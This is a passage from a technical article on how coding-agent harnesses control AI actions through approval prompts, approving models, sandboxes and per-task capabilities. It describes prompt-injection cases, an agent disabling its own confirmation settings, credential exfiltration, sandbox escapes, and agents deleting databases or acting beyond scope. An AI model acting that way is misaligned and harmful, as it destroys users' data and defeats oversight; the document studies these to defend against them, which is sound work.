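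If the shell stays, the limits have to apply to the process it starts and to all of that process's descendants. The same limits are needed even without a shell, because an agent with only an editing tool and the typed `run_tests` can still put any code into the date function and have pytest execute it. Without limits on the pytest process, that code can open everything in the right-hand column of the table. If the process can access only the project folder and has no network, the code cannot reach the developer's private keys, however often the agent runs it.

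## When does asking the user to confirm help?

If nothing limits what a shell command can reach, the developer is usually the last check on it. Most coding agents can ask for confirmation before running a risky tool call. The developer can catch mistakes that no fixed rule would, because they know which files belong to a colleague and which database is live. But each request also interrupts a developer who uses the agent to save time.

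Microsoft's *Your first agent session*, a tutorial for VS Code, describes three approval levels. Under Default Approvals, the editor follows the user's saved settings and asks about anything they don't cover. Bypass Approvals lets every tool call run, but the agent still stops when it needs a decision from the user. Autopilot also lets every call run, and the agent makes those decisions itself until it judges the task complete.

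VS Code has since renamed Default Approvals to Manual permissions and Bypass Approvals to Allow all, and has moved Autopilot to a separate list of agent modes. It has also added a level called Assisted permissions, in which a language model judges each call and the user sees only the ones the model doesn't approve. Snowflake's *Permission modes* still uses two of the old names for CoCo, the cloud data company's coding agent.

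Users can easily misjudge how much an approval level covers. In CoCo, switching to Bypass Approvals in one chat changes the level for every chat in every project on the machine. In VS Code, the level applies to one session, but sessions in a separate worktree (a second working copy of the repository) always use Allow all. A worktree keeps the agent's edits separate from the developer's, but Microsoft points out that it does not restrict commands or network access. Without a sandbox, then, a worktree does not make the developer's private keys any less exposed.

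### How far a saved approval reaches

A developer who approves a command can also tell the harness to stop asking about it. In VS Code, the approval can cover the exact command, a command prefix or all terminal commands. The developer also chooses whether it lasts for one call, for the session, for the project (which VS Code calls a workspace) or permanently. The newer Copilot harness offers "Allow Once" first and puts the broader options in a menu. Approvals for a whole workspace remain in an older harness that Microsoft will remove in February 2027.

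Approval for a website covers one host and none of its subdomains, which is fairly narrow. Approval for a folder is broader than it sounds, because it covers the whole Git repository around the selected file.

Saved approvals add up. Let *A*<sub>0</sub> be the set of calls that run without confirmation on the day the developer installs the agent, and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> the calls that the *i*th permanent approval covers. After *k* such approvals, the set is

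*A*<sub>*k*</sub> = *A*<sub>0</sub> ∪ *a*<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ *a*<sub>*k*</sub>

The list of approved commands never shrinks unless the developer removes a rule. Suppose that in March an agent asks to run the date test through `uv`, a tool for managing Python projects. The developer trusts `uv` and permanently approves the prefix. But `uv` can start any Python program, so the approval covers far more than that test. In September, in a different project, the agent reads a stranger's bug report and proposes a harmful command that begins with `uv`. The developer sees no confirmation request and may not remember the approval from March.

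Broad permission rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent, at another 43%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with confirmation switched off altogether.

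Many of these rules probably began as a way to stop the interruptions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and they warn against treating such rules as evidence of a preference. A harness that offers "always allow" after the tenth click could lead a tired user to create a permanent rule.

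### Why users approve nearly everything

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, the best-known figure on the subject. By August 2026 the company put it at 97%. Most of the requests are harmless and approving them is correct, so such numbers can't prove that nobody reads the prompts, though people often quote them as proof.

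Some notation helps here. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the chance that the user rejects a harmful one, and *f* the chance that the user rejects a harmless one. The approval rate is then

*h*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)

An approval rate of 93% on 10,000 requests means 700 rejections. If 100 of the requests are harmful, one reviewer might reject all 100 along with 600 harmless ones, while another might reject 700 harmless requests and approve every harmful one. Both have the same approval rate, but *d* is 1 for the first reviewer and 0 for the second.

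The hopeless reviewer is more plausible than it may seem, because developers stop agents for many reasons besides safety. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they step in, 65% chose a misunderstood task or a wrong direction, and 34% chose a risky or destructive command.

Users rarely reject a request, about one in 14 times at a 93% approval rate and one in 33 at 97%. By comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work. So the same people can say no when they have something substantial to judge, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

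### How many harmful requests do people catch?

Measuring *d* requires showing people harmful requests and counting how many they reject. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

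Researchers use the term "approval fatigue" for the decline in detection as prompts accumulate. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical developer who sees 100 requests a day on 250 days a year. An assumed one in 1,000 of these requests is harmful, which makes 25 harmful requests a year.

| Who reviews, and when | Detection rate | Stopped per year | Approved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.25 | 23.75 |
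| A person, average in the study | 13.6% | 3.4 | 21.6 |
| A person, early in a session | 17% | 4.25 | 20.75 |
| Claude Code's approving model, on the same commands | 89% | 22.25 | 2.75 |

Asking the user to confirm less often solves only part of the problem. Anthropic found that a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, but in this example a fresh reviewer stops only three more of the 25 harmful requests than a tired one. Even the fresh testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so the requests must have been hard to judge, or the testers saw little reason to try.

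The second explanation is plausible, because the testers had no code of their own at stake, and a developer connected to a live database would probably check more carefully. Anthropic also published the study to support making its approving model the default.

Still, most developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code and 67% among the rest, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers allowed for how much each group used agents. The survey can't show why, but it gives little reason to hope that warnings alone will make people careful.

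In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read confirmation requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. A third said they had become less careful over time. Experienced users may be supervising in another way. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that they approve automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. Interrupting works when an agent is heading slowly in the wrong direction, but not against a deletion that takes nine seconds, like the one at PocketOS.

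People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time. It probably helped that each action was described in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, and that there were only 18 to read. But the study differs from Anthropic's in too many ways to tell how much these two things mattered.

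The participants were also selective about what they approved. In the group that decided on everything, about 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but about 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. People seem able to recognise a harmful consequence when it is stated in the request.

Another of Yan's groups first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. These rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval did. The participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw.

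### Sorting calls into four tiers

One way to save attention is to ask only about the calls that need it. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, propose four tiers for coding agents:

- **silent**: reading inside the project
- **logged**: writing to project files, with an entry in an activity feed
- **confirmed**: shell commands, network requests and access to other projects
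- **blocked**: access to credentials and changes to the system

The tiers match what practitioners say they want. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never grant administrator rights. However, Maloyan and Namiot proposed the tiers in a review of earlier research and did not test them on developers. The following example applies the tiers to eight calls that an agent might make while repairing the date function.

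| Call | Tier | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file with the date function | Silent | The developer has nothing to decide |
| Swap day and month in that file | Logged | Version control can undo it |
| Change the file that defines the project's test command | Logged | Confirmation would be safer, since the next test run obeys this file |
| Run pytest on one test file | Confirmed | The agent may need to do this many times |
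| Fetch a web page about date formats | Confirmed | The address can carry data out |
| Read a helper function in another project | Confirmed | The developer may know that the other project is confidential |
| Open `.env` in this project | Blocked | It is also a read inside the project, so the stricter tier has to win |
| Add a scheduled job to the laptop | Blocked | The job would outlast the task |

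The third call shows that "project files" is too broad a class. Snowflake's CoCo edits most files in a project without asking, but by default it requires approval for `package.json`, `.env`, the editor's settings and everything in Git's own folder. Most of these files control what other programs do or hold secrets.

Running the tests is a bigger problem, because it is among the most frequent things a coding agent does. If every run needs a click, the tiers bring back the fatigue they were meant to prevent. And the click does not protect much, since it approves whatever the test code does. Using the earlier notation *E*(*c*, *σ*) for the effects of command *c* when the computer is in state *σ*, a strict version of the scheme would set

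tier(*c*) = the strictest tier of any effect in *E*(*c*, *σ*)

An unrestricted test run could do almost anything, so it would fall in the blocked tier, and the agent could never check its work. The harness can move test runs to a milder tier only if something else prevents the worst effects.

A compulsory prompt makes sense for the few actions that are both rare and dangerous. CoCo always asks before it runs code in a browser page, whatever the approval mode or the administrator's policy. Snowflake's reason is that a user could otherwise save an approval during a harmless first use, and a malicious page could later use the same tool to send data out unnoticed. CoCo also always asks before its browser tool reads the clipboard, which may hold a password. In VS Code, users can make a similar exception for any tool, and the confirmation box then no longer has an option to save the approval.

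### Letting a model approve

Tiers sort calls by type, while a second language model can evaluate each call in context. Several products now let such a model approve most requests for the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and finds sizeable gaps in transparency and user control.

Anthropic has published error rates for its approving model. The first version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a request to clean up a set of code changes does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

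Such a model could make confirmation more useful if it passed its doubtful cases to the user, as VS Code's Assisted permissions does. Suppose it stopped 89% of harmful calls and 0.4% of harmless ones, two rates reported by Anthropic. The developer with 25,000 requests a year, 25 of them harmful, would then see about 122, of which 22 would be harmful. A person seems much more likely to read a prompt that appears roughly once every two working days and has nearly a one in five chance of being harmful. The developer would still never see the three or so harmful calls that the model let through. The two rates come from different tests, so this is only an illustration.

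Independent results are worse. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. When an agent proposed an action outside its permitted scope, the model responsible for approving actions let it through 54% of the time in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

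The approving models missed out-of-scope actions mainly because they lacked information. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the approving model allows it. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the tool output. After the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted owner, component and environment, the models missed between 8% and 26% of these actions and also blocked fewer legitimate ones.

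Yang and colleagues then had the agents repeat the whole tasks with that sentence included. In 384 runs, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. This suggests that stating the boundary before the task can often help more than repeatedly asking for confirmation during it. However, the researchers knew the right boundary when they wrote the sentence, while a developer may not think of the colleague's files until the agent is about to delete them. Asking for confirmation is most useful in that situation, because only the developer has the information needed to decide.

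Asking the user to confirm helps little when the user has been deceived. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like a routine task but contained an instruction to send out credentials. The employee ran it, and Claude carried out the instruction in 24 of 25 repetitions. An approving model that compares each action with the user's request would not catch this, because the instruction was part of the request. The employee trusted the task and would probably have approved the steps too.

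### What the request has to show

Asking the user to confirm helps only when the prompt gives them enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts. In 31, a prompt had shown the command but not its effect on files. Long commands are hard to read, and a short command that starts a script may not show what the script will do.

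For a file, the request should show the change itself and where the path leads after the harness has followed every link. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show the old and new lines side by side, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands, without looking closely.

A request to confirm a command should show the full text that will run, the folder it will run in and, if the command starts a script, some way to see the script's contents. A request to confirm anything that uses the network should name the real destination. The same upload of code can be routine or a leak depending on whether the destination repository is private or public, and Claude Code's approving model now checks this before the upload. In some sessions, VS Code separates the decision to contact a website from the decision to let the page into the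 model's input. The first decision protects the developer's data, and the second gives some protection against prompt injection.

In *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, Mascellino (2026) reported in July that the approval prompts of six products could fall short of this standard. Three vendors treated this as a flaw and fixed it, but Anthropic argued that a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit is responsible for the decision.

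The approval also has to apply to the action the user saw. CoCo ties a database approval to the exact statement, so changing the target or an argument triggers a new request. Calls to stored procedures (programs kept inside the database) can prompt again even after the user chooses "always allow", because the agent can't always tell what they do.

Another approach is to ask for approval of a command's effects instead of its text. The harness in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) can roll a command back if the approver blocks it. A developer could then decide whether to accept, say, three changed files instead of a line of shell code, at least when the effects can be undone.

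After a user refuses a command, an agent often looks for another way to reach the same goal. A developer who refuses a deletion command might want a safer command or might not want anything deleted at all. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between the two, so that they don't have to keep refusing different versions of the same idea.

### Who may change the rules

Confirmation helps only if the approval settings stay as the developer left them. In 2025, GitHub Copilot could edit the file that held its own approval settings, so text planted in a bug report or a code comment could lead the agent to switch off confirmation. Every later tool call would then run without asking the user. According to Maloyan and Namiot, nobody had treated the setting as security-sensitive. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025 by requiring the user to switch on auto-approval explicitly. Anthropic's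 approving model blocks changes to the agent's own permission settings by default.

A project can also include its own settings. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest, Claude Code read a settings file from a newly downloaded repository before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code ask before reading the file. Anthropic's *permission modes* now states that a project's own settings cannot start a session in auto mode or switch off the permission checks. They can still select a mode that accepts edits automatically, and in that mode Claude Code also runs common file commands, including deletion, inside the project without asking.

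A safer general rule is that a less trusted source may tighten the limits but never loosen them. If the organisation permits the set of calls *O*, the user permits *U* and the project permits *P*, the harness should allow only

*O* ∩ *U* ∩ *P*

With this rule, a hostile project can make the agent less useful but can't give it new rights. Each saved approval, by contrast, adds to what the agent may do, so it belongs inside *U* and should never override *O*.

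Organisations can enforce part of this through settings that developers cannot change. Administrators can disable Bypass Approvals in CoCo, which also resets anyone who had it on, and they can switch off auto mode in Claude Code. In VS Code, a company-wide default is not enough, because developers can still switch to any level the company hasn't blocked. A company that blocks the bypass mode should also review saved approvals, because a permanent rule allowing every Python command gives the agent much the same freedom.

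The default matters most when nobody is there to answer a prompt. If Claude Code runs from a script with no permission mode set, it denies any call that would need approval unless the developer has set up another way to approve it. CoCo prompts the user instead when its approving model fails. Both defaults can stall a job overnight, but a stalled job is easier to fix than a deleted database.

Anthropic also keeps a list of protected paths, and Claude Code doesn't automatically approve writes to them unless the user has made its bypass mode available. Deny rules hold even in that mode. Microsoft likewise offers extra review for edits to sensitive files, but cautions that this review does not restrict the file system. A shell command, or a test the developer has approved, may still be able to write to the same file. The permission settings are safe only if they are stored where the operating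 system stops the agent's processes from writing.

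## What does a sandbox add?

A program has to go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection, and the operating system normally decides whether to allow it based on which user is running the program. In a sandbox, the operating system also checks each request against limits that the harness set before the program started. It can refuse any request outside those limits without having to interpret the command that led to it.

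This avoids the main weakness of rules about commands. In the earlier notation, *E*(*c*, *σ*) is the set of effects of command *c* when the computer is in state *σ*. If *B* is the set of effects that the sandbox permits, the command can achieve at most

*E*(*c*, *σ*) ∩ *B*

Nobody can fully predict *E*(*c*, *σ*) for a test run, because the agent can edit the files that the test runner loads. But the sandbox keeps the result inside *B* whatever those files contain. Zed already had rules about commands when it added a sandbox, and explains that no set of such rules could achieve the same restrictions.

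The limits also apply to every process that a sandboxed command starts. If pytest starts a second program, and that program starts a shell, all three have the same limits. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the slowdown as minimal, though some file operations may be slightly slower.

### How Claude Code's sandbox works

Claude Code's sandbox uses tools that others built for restricting programs. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, which comes with the system. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, which starts a program in a namespace, a separate view of the computer with its own files and network. Windows users can get the same protection by running Claude Code in WSL2, a Linux system inside Windows, but commands on Windows itself run without a sandbox.

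Suppose the developer switches the sandbox on and asks the agent to repair the date function. Pytest can then write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. If the test code tries to change a file in another project, the operating system blocks the change.

The sandbox also protects some files inside the project, including Claude Code's own settings, the editor's settings, and the scripts that Git runs automatically. A command that could change these might gain more rights the next time one of those programs started. Users can't exempt a single protected path, so they can lift the protection only by switching off the file limits altogether.

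Reading is much less restricted. By default, a sandboxed command can read nearly every file on the computer, including those that hold passwords. The developer can block chosen files, or the whole home folder apart from the project, but Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block. Claude Code can also mask a token so that a command can use it without holding the real value. The command gets a placeholder, and Claude Code inserts the real value only when a request leaves for an approved host.

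A sandboxed command has no direct route to the network. On Linux, it runs in a namespace with no connection to the developer's network. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to a proxy, a program that passes requests on. The proxy runs on the developer's machine but outside the sandbox, and checks each host's name against a list of approved hosts, which starts empty. When a command needs a host that isn't on the list, Claude Code asks the developer in an ordinary session, while in auto mode the approving model reviews the request.

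Most database drivers don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to an approved host. A developer whose tests need a database therefore has to run them outside the sandbox.

The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's file and web tools follow the harness's permission rules instead, and hooks and local MCP servers run with the developer's full access. A sandbox setting that blocks reading a file such as `.env` therefore stops pytest, run from the shell, from reading it, but doesn't stop the `Read` tool. A rule denying the file to the `Read` tool blocks both, because Claude Code copies such rules into the sandbox's settings.

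### Why file limits and network limits need each other

To leak a secret, a process has to read it and then send it somewhere. Limits on file access alone can't prevent this, because the agent has to read the project to work on it, and a company's source code may be secret. If the network is open, any command can send that code out. Under Claude Code's default settings, a command could also send out private keys.

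Limits on the network fail if a command can write anywhere. The command can change a file that another program will run later, such as a script that starts with each new terminal window. That program runs outside the sandbox and has the network access that the command lacked.

The February exercise at Anthropic, in which an employee unknowingly gave Claude an instruction to send out credentials, shows how the two limits can back each other up. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have stopped this, by keeping the credentials out of reach and blocking the upload. But if Claude Code asks whether to connect to the unfamiliar host, the employee who has just been deceived makes the decision. A stricter setting refuses every host not on the list without asking.

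Even a short list of allowed network destinations can permit too much. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its list included them. An outside researcher found that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to the attacker's account on those servers. The proxy enforcing the list checked each request's destination but not whose account it used. Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that rejects any request without the session's own token.

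Anthropic now regards approving a domain as permission to use everything the domain offers. Kilo's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for the coding agent Kilo Code, similarly warns that approving GitHub's address permits whatever the user's token permits, in every repository the token covers. Claude Code's proxy normally doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't distinguish a harmless download from an upload.

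Network limits also leave one connection open by design. The harness sends what the agent reads to the model, which usually runs on the vendor's servers. Kilo points out that a password can leave the machine this way even when commands have no network access.

### What the 84% figure measures

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the post that introduced the sandbox, reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% "in our internal usage". Anthropic was measuring its own product on its own staff, and the post doesn't give the number of people or the length of the comparison. Most of the prompts removed were probably for harmless actions, since users accepted about 93% of permission prompts.

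The figure is about convenience and doesn't count attacks stopped. A harness that approved everything would cut prompts by 100% and stop nothing.

Claude Code's sandbox has two modes, which place the same limits on files and the network. In auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt. In regular permissions mode, Claude Code still prompts for approval, so the sandbox barely reduces the number of prompts a developer sees.

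Measuring how much security a sandbox adds would require running the same attacks with it on and off. Past accidents give a rough idea of what it could prevent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted home folders, mostly in full-access mode, which has no sandbox. A sandbox that blocked writes outside the project would have prevented those deletions, unless the home folder was the project.

It is less clear whether a sandbox would have helped with the PocketOS deletion. It would have done so only if it had kept the agent from reading the stray token or contacting the hosting provider. At Replit, the agent was supposed to have access to the database, and Replit used the same database for live data and for the agent's ordinary work. A sandbox strict enough to protect the data would also have blocked that work.

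### Which products have it on

The word "sandbox" covers quite different protections. The table compares the documented defaults of six products. The documentation is from October 2026 for Claude Code, November for Kilo Code and August for Zed.

| Product | On by default? | Outbound network in the sandbox | The agent's file tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Closed, with approval for new hosts | Outside the sandbox |
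| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | No | Open | Outside the sandbox |
| Zed | Yes, since version 1.14 | Closed until the user approves | Outside the sandbox |
| OpenAI Codex | Yes | Closed unless the user enables it | Permission profiles can limit edits to the workspace |
| Kilo Code | No | Closed | Writes covered, reads unrestricted |
| GitLab Duo, run locally | No container isolation | No sandbox, so open | The harness keeps them inside the repository |

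VS Code's default is the easiest to misunderstand. In August, VS Code's *AI settings reference* listed the sandbox as off by default, with an "on" setting that isolated both files and the network. By early December, Microsoft said that turning on the sandbox does not block outbound network access, which users have to configure separately. Users can check the effective limits by running `/sandbox policy` in a Copilot session.

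The open network matters more because VS Code can run sandboxed commands without asking. A developer who switches on the sandbox for safety might see fewer prompts. If the network is still open, a command could then send the project's source code to a stranger without a prompt that might have appeared before.

In another respect, VS Code is stricter than Claude Code. According to VS Code's documentation, its sandbox keeps its limits when the user selects "Allow all". If a Claude Code user bypasses permission checks, sandboxed commands can contact new hosts without approval unless a stricter network setting is on.

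OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex keeps network access off by default in its app, command-line program and editor extension. For its own staff, OpenAI adds a company-wide policy, described in *Running Codex safely*, that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This takes more work than an on/off switch, but it lets an agent download a library without giving it access to the rest of the internet.

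GitLab warns that its local agents run without container isolation, so the limit on their file tools doesn't extend to the shell.

Kilo covers more of its own tools than most of the others. Its file tools make changes through a sandboxed process, and the agent can't call tools from MCP servers while network limits are on. dsebastien's *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing* describes a weaker arrangement in Copilot's command-line program, where the file tools follow the sandbox policy but the operating system doesn't enforce it on them. A bug in the harness could therefore let a file tool bypass the policy.

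Products also differ in what happens when the sandbox can't start, for instance if bubblewrap is missing. Kilo doesn't run the tool. Claude Code runs the command without a sandbox unless the user or administrator has configured it to stop. Zed's *Sandboxing* says that Zed may also run commands without a sandbox on Linux, with a warning in the tool's output. A company that relies on the sandbox should block commands when it can't start, even though a missing package will then halt work.

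### One boundary for many tasks

A developer usually sets up a sandbox once for a project and then uses the agent for many different jobs. Let *N*<sub>*i*</sub> be the rights that task *i* needs. A policy *B* that never blocks legitimate work has to satisfy

*N*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *N*<sub>2</sub> ∪ … ∪ *N*<sub>*m*</sub> ⊆ *B*

During task *i*, the agent then holds the surplus *B* ∖ *N*<sub>*i*</sub>. For example, the date repair needs neither a network connection nor a credential. But tomorrow's task may be to upgrade a library, which requires downloading it, and the next to publish the changes, which requires a GitHub login. A policy that allows all three tasks gives the agent the connection and the login during the date repair too.

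GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* takes the loose approach. Its default policy for Copilot lets the agent install dependencies, push changes and open a pull request, and GitHub suggests tightening it for repositories that don't need the network or the user's credentials. That is sensible for a product that has to work on the first day. But the need varies between tasks in the same repository, and few people will edit a policy before each one. (Kim and colleagues compare FLOWSH with both a loose and a strict sandbox.)

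A strict policy causes problems when developers make exceptions to it. Kilo never lets sandboxed commands write to Git's own folder, so every commit (a recorded version of the project) requires the user's approval. Once the user approves, the whole command runs with no file or network limits. Claude Code allows most writes to that folder and protects only the parts that could make Git run other programs, so an ordinary commit can stay inside the sandbox.

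Claude Code also lets the model ask to retry a command outside the sandbox if the sandbox made it fail. In manual mode, the developer normally sees a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed, but a saved approval that matches the command also approves the retry. The permanent approval for `uv` from March would therefore let a command starting with `uv` leave the sandbox without a prompt. Administrators and users can switch off these retries.

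A sandbox can also have flaws. Zed gives the example of a path that changes after the user approves it but before the sandbox starts, so that the approval applies to the wrong folder. On Linux, Zed's sandbox detects this and refuses to run the command, though Zed can't fully guarantee the check for files on a Windows drive. In Anthropic's experience, long-established isolation software has been dependable, and the part that failed was a newer proxy Anthropic built itself.

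The agent's finished work also has to leave the sandbox to be of any use. After the agent repairs the date function, the developer may run the tests in an ordinary terminal, where the new code has the developer's full rights. Some editors also run programs that analyse a project in the background, and these may execute parts of it before the developer has read the changes. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July on escapes in which programs outside the sandbox read an agent's output.

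Blocking writes to files that other programs automatically load closes some of these routes, but it can't close them all, because the agent's job is to write code that other programs run. Zed advises users to review changes before committing them and to disable analysis programs that execute project code. Review still depends on the developer's attention, though one finished set of changes is easier to concentrate on than a hundred separate commands.

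### Containers and remote machines

A developer can instead put the whole agent inside one boundary. A container gives a group of processes its own files and, depending on the setup, its own network. According to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, Claude Code's built-in sandbox leaves file tools, MCP servers and hooks on the developer's machine, while running Claude Code itself in a container or virtual machine puts them inside the boundary too. Tests and other project programs can also run in the container, so the developer can try unreviewed code without bringing it back to the laptop.

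GitLab recommends running its local agents in a container with access to only the necessary files, credentials that the developer supplies as needed, and a restricted network. Somebody has to choose and maintain those settings, because a container that can open the whole home folder and contact any address protects very little.

Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to files and hardware. A flaw in the kernel could let a program escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program has to get past another barrier to reach the host. Virtual machines used to start slowly and use a lot of memory, but the-gigi (2026), in *cc deep dive 12 lock him up*, describes Docker's small virtual machines as starting nearly as fast as containers and using about as much memory.

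Anthropic put Claude Cowork in a full virtual machine because it didn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. On the user's computer, the machine can access only the folder the user selects and the `.claude` folder, which holds Claude's settings. Login details stay outside the machine. At first the agent loop also ran inside, so a startup failure made the whole product unusable. Anthropic moved the loop out but still runs code inside, and says the change had little effect on security. Companies also complained that their security software could no longer monitor the agent. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, though this doesn't replace live monitoring.

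Running the agent on a remote machine keeps its commands off the developer's laptop, so they can't reach the private keys and other projects stored there. In Claude Code's web version, the agent has full access to its temporary server, but the real Git credentials are kept outside it, so even a command that searches the entire server can't find them. When the agent pushes changes, a proxy checks that they are going only to the permitted branch and then adds the credentials.

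Cloud sandboxes cost more than local ones and are less convenient. GitHub (2026) includes local sandboxes in a standard Copilot seat, while dsebastien notes that cloud sessions, which run in temporary Linux virtual machines, cost extra based on use. Cloud sessions also send the code to another company's servers. Microsoft says that VS Code's cloud sessions don't automatically receive uncommitted changes or the editor's extension tools, and that local approval and sandbox settings don't apply to them.

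A remote machine protects outside services only if the agent's network access or credentials are also limited. If PocketOS had run its agent on a rented server but left the same token in a readable file, the agent could still have deleted the database. Keeping that token off the machine, or replacing it with one that worked only in the test environment, would have protected the database whether the agent ran locally or on a rented server.

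## Can rights be fixed for each task before the agent reads anything untrusted?

Setting an agent's rights separately for each task would remove the unneeded rights that a project-wide sandbox leaves. But an agent that has already read a stranger's bug report may request whatever rights the report suggests. Bouras and colleagues built a harness called CapScope that sets the rights before the agent opens any of the project's files, using only the developer's request and the files' names.

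### Permissions that the model never holds

CapScope stores each permission as a capability, which consists of a type of effect and a test on the arguments of a tool call. The effect types are reading, writing and executing. In symbols, a capability is

*c* = Cap[*e*, *φ*]

where *e* is the effect type and *φ* is a function that returns true or false for any arguments. If eff(*t*) is the effect type of tool *t*, the capability covers a proposed call (*t*, **a**) when

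eff(*t*) = *e* and *φ*(**a**) is true

For example, a capability might have the effect type "write" and the test "is this path inside `src`?" It would cover editing the date function in that folder, but not editing the tests or running a command.

CapScope resolves the links in a path before testing it. It splits compound commands as VS Code does, then checks each part's program and first arguments against a list of permitted ones.

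In classic capability systems, a program holds an unforgeable permission and presents it to act. Hardy proposed this as a remedy for the confused deputy problem. CapScope keeps the capabilities in the harness, outside the model's input, while the model still names files and commands as text. The harness follows three rules when using the capabilities.

Minting, which creates new authority, begins with a separate call to a language model. The model receives the request and the list of file names, and predicts which files and commands the whole task will need. Ordinary code then checks the prediction and turns it into a fixed set of capabilities called the ceiling. The ceiling lasts for one session, so it doesn't grow from month to month as saved approvals do.

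Derivation passes some of that authority on. CapScope assumes that an orchestrator, a coordinating agent, divides the work among sub-agents. For each one, the orchestrator proposes a set of capabilities *C*′, and the harness compares it with the ceiling *D*. It installs only

*C*″ = {*c*′ ∈ *C*′ : *c*′ ≼ *c* for some *c* ∈ *D*}

Here *c*′ ≼ *c* means that both have the same effect type and *c* accepts every argument that *c*′ accepts. The harness drops the other requests. It can also add a permission the orchestrator forgot, such as letting a test-running agent run tests, but only within the ceiling.

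Before every call, the harness checks whether the calling agent's store holds a capability that covers the call, and refuses the call if it doesn't. This check is called invocation.

Under these rules, every tool call that runs must be permitted by the ceiling. A sentence in a README can change which tool calls the model generates, but it can't expand what the harness allows. The weak spot is the list of file names, because a contributor can choose those too. Bouras and colleagues left attacks through file names out of their evaluation.

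### A refused write

The same paper's tampered test file, which prints a false notice about a signing key, illustrates how the rules work. The developer has asked for a fix to a login module's failing tests. The harness sets the ceiling, and the orchestrator then starts a "runner", a sub-agent that only runs the tests.

| | Read with the file tool | Write | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for the task | The whole project | `src` | `pytest` and `mypy src/`, a type checker |
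| Runner | `tests` | Nothing | `pytest` |

The runner opens the test file and runs pytest, both of which it is allowed to do. The false notice is now in the model's input, and the model proposes writing the attacker's key into a source file. The write is within the ceiling because the file is in `src`, but the runner has no write capability, so the harness refuses. A different sub-agent, the patcher, can write to `src` and makes the real repair.

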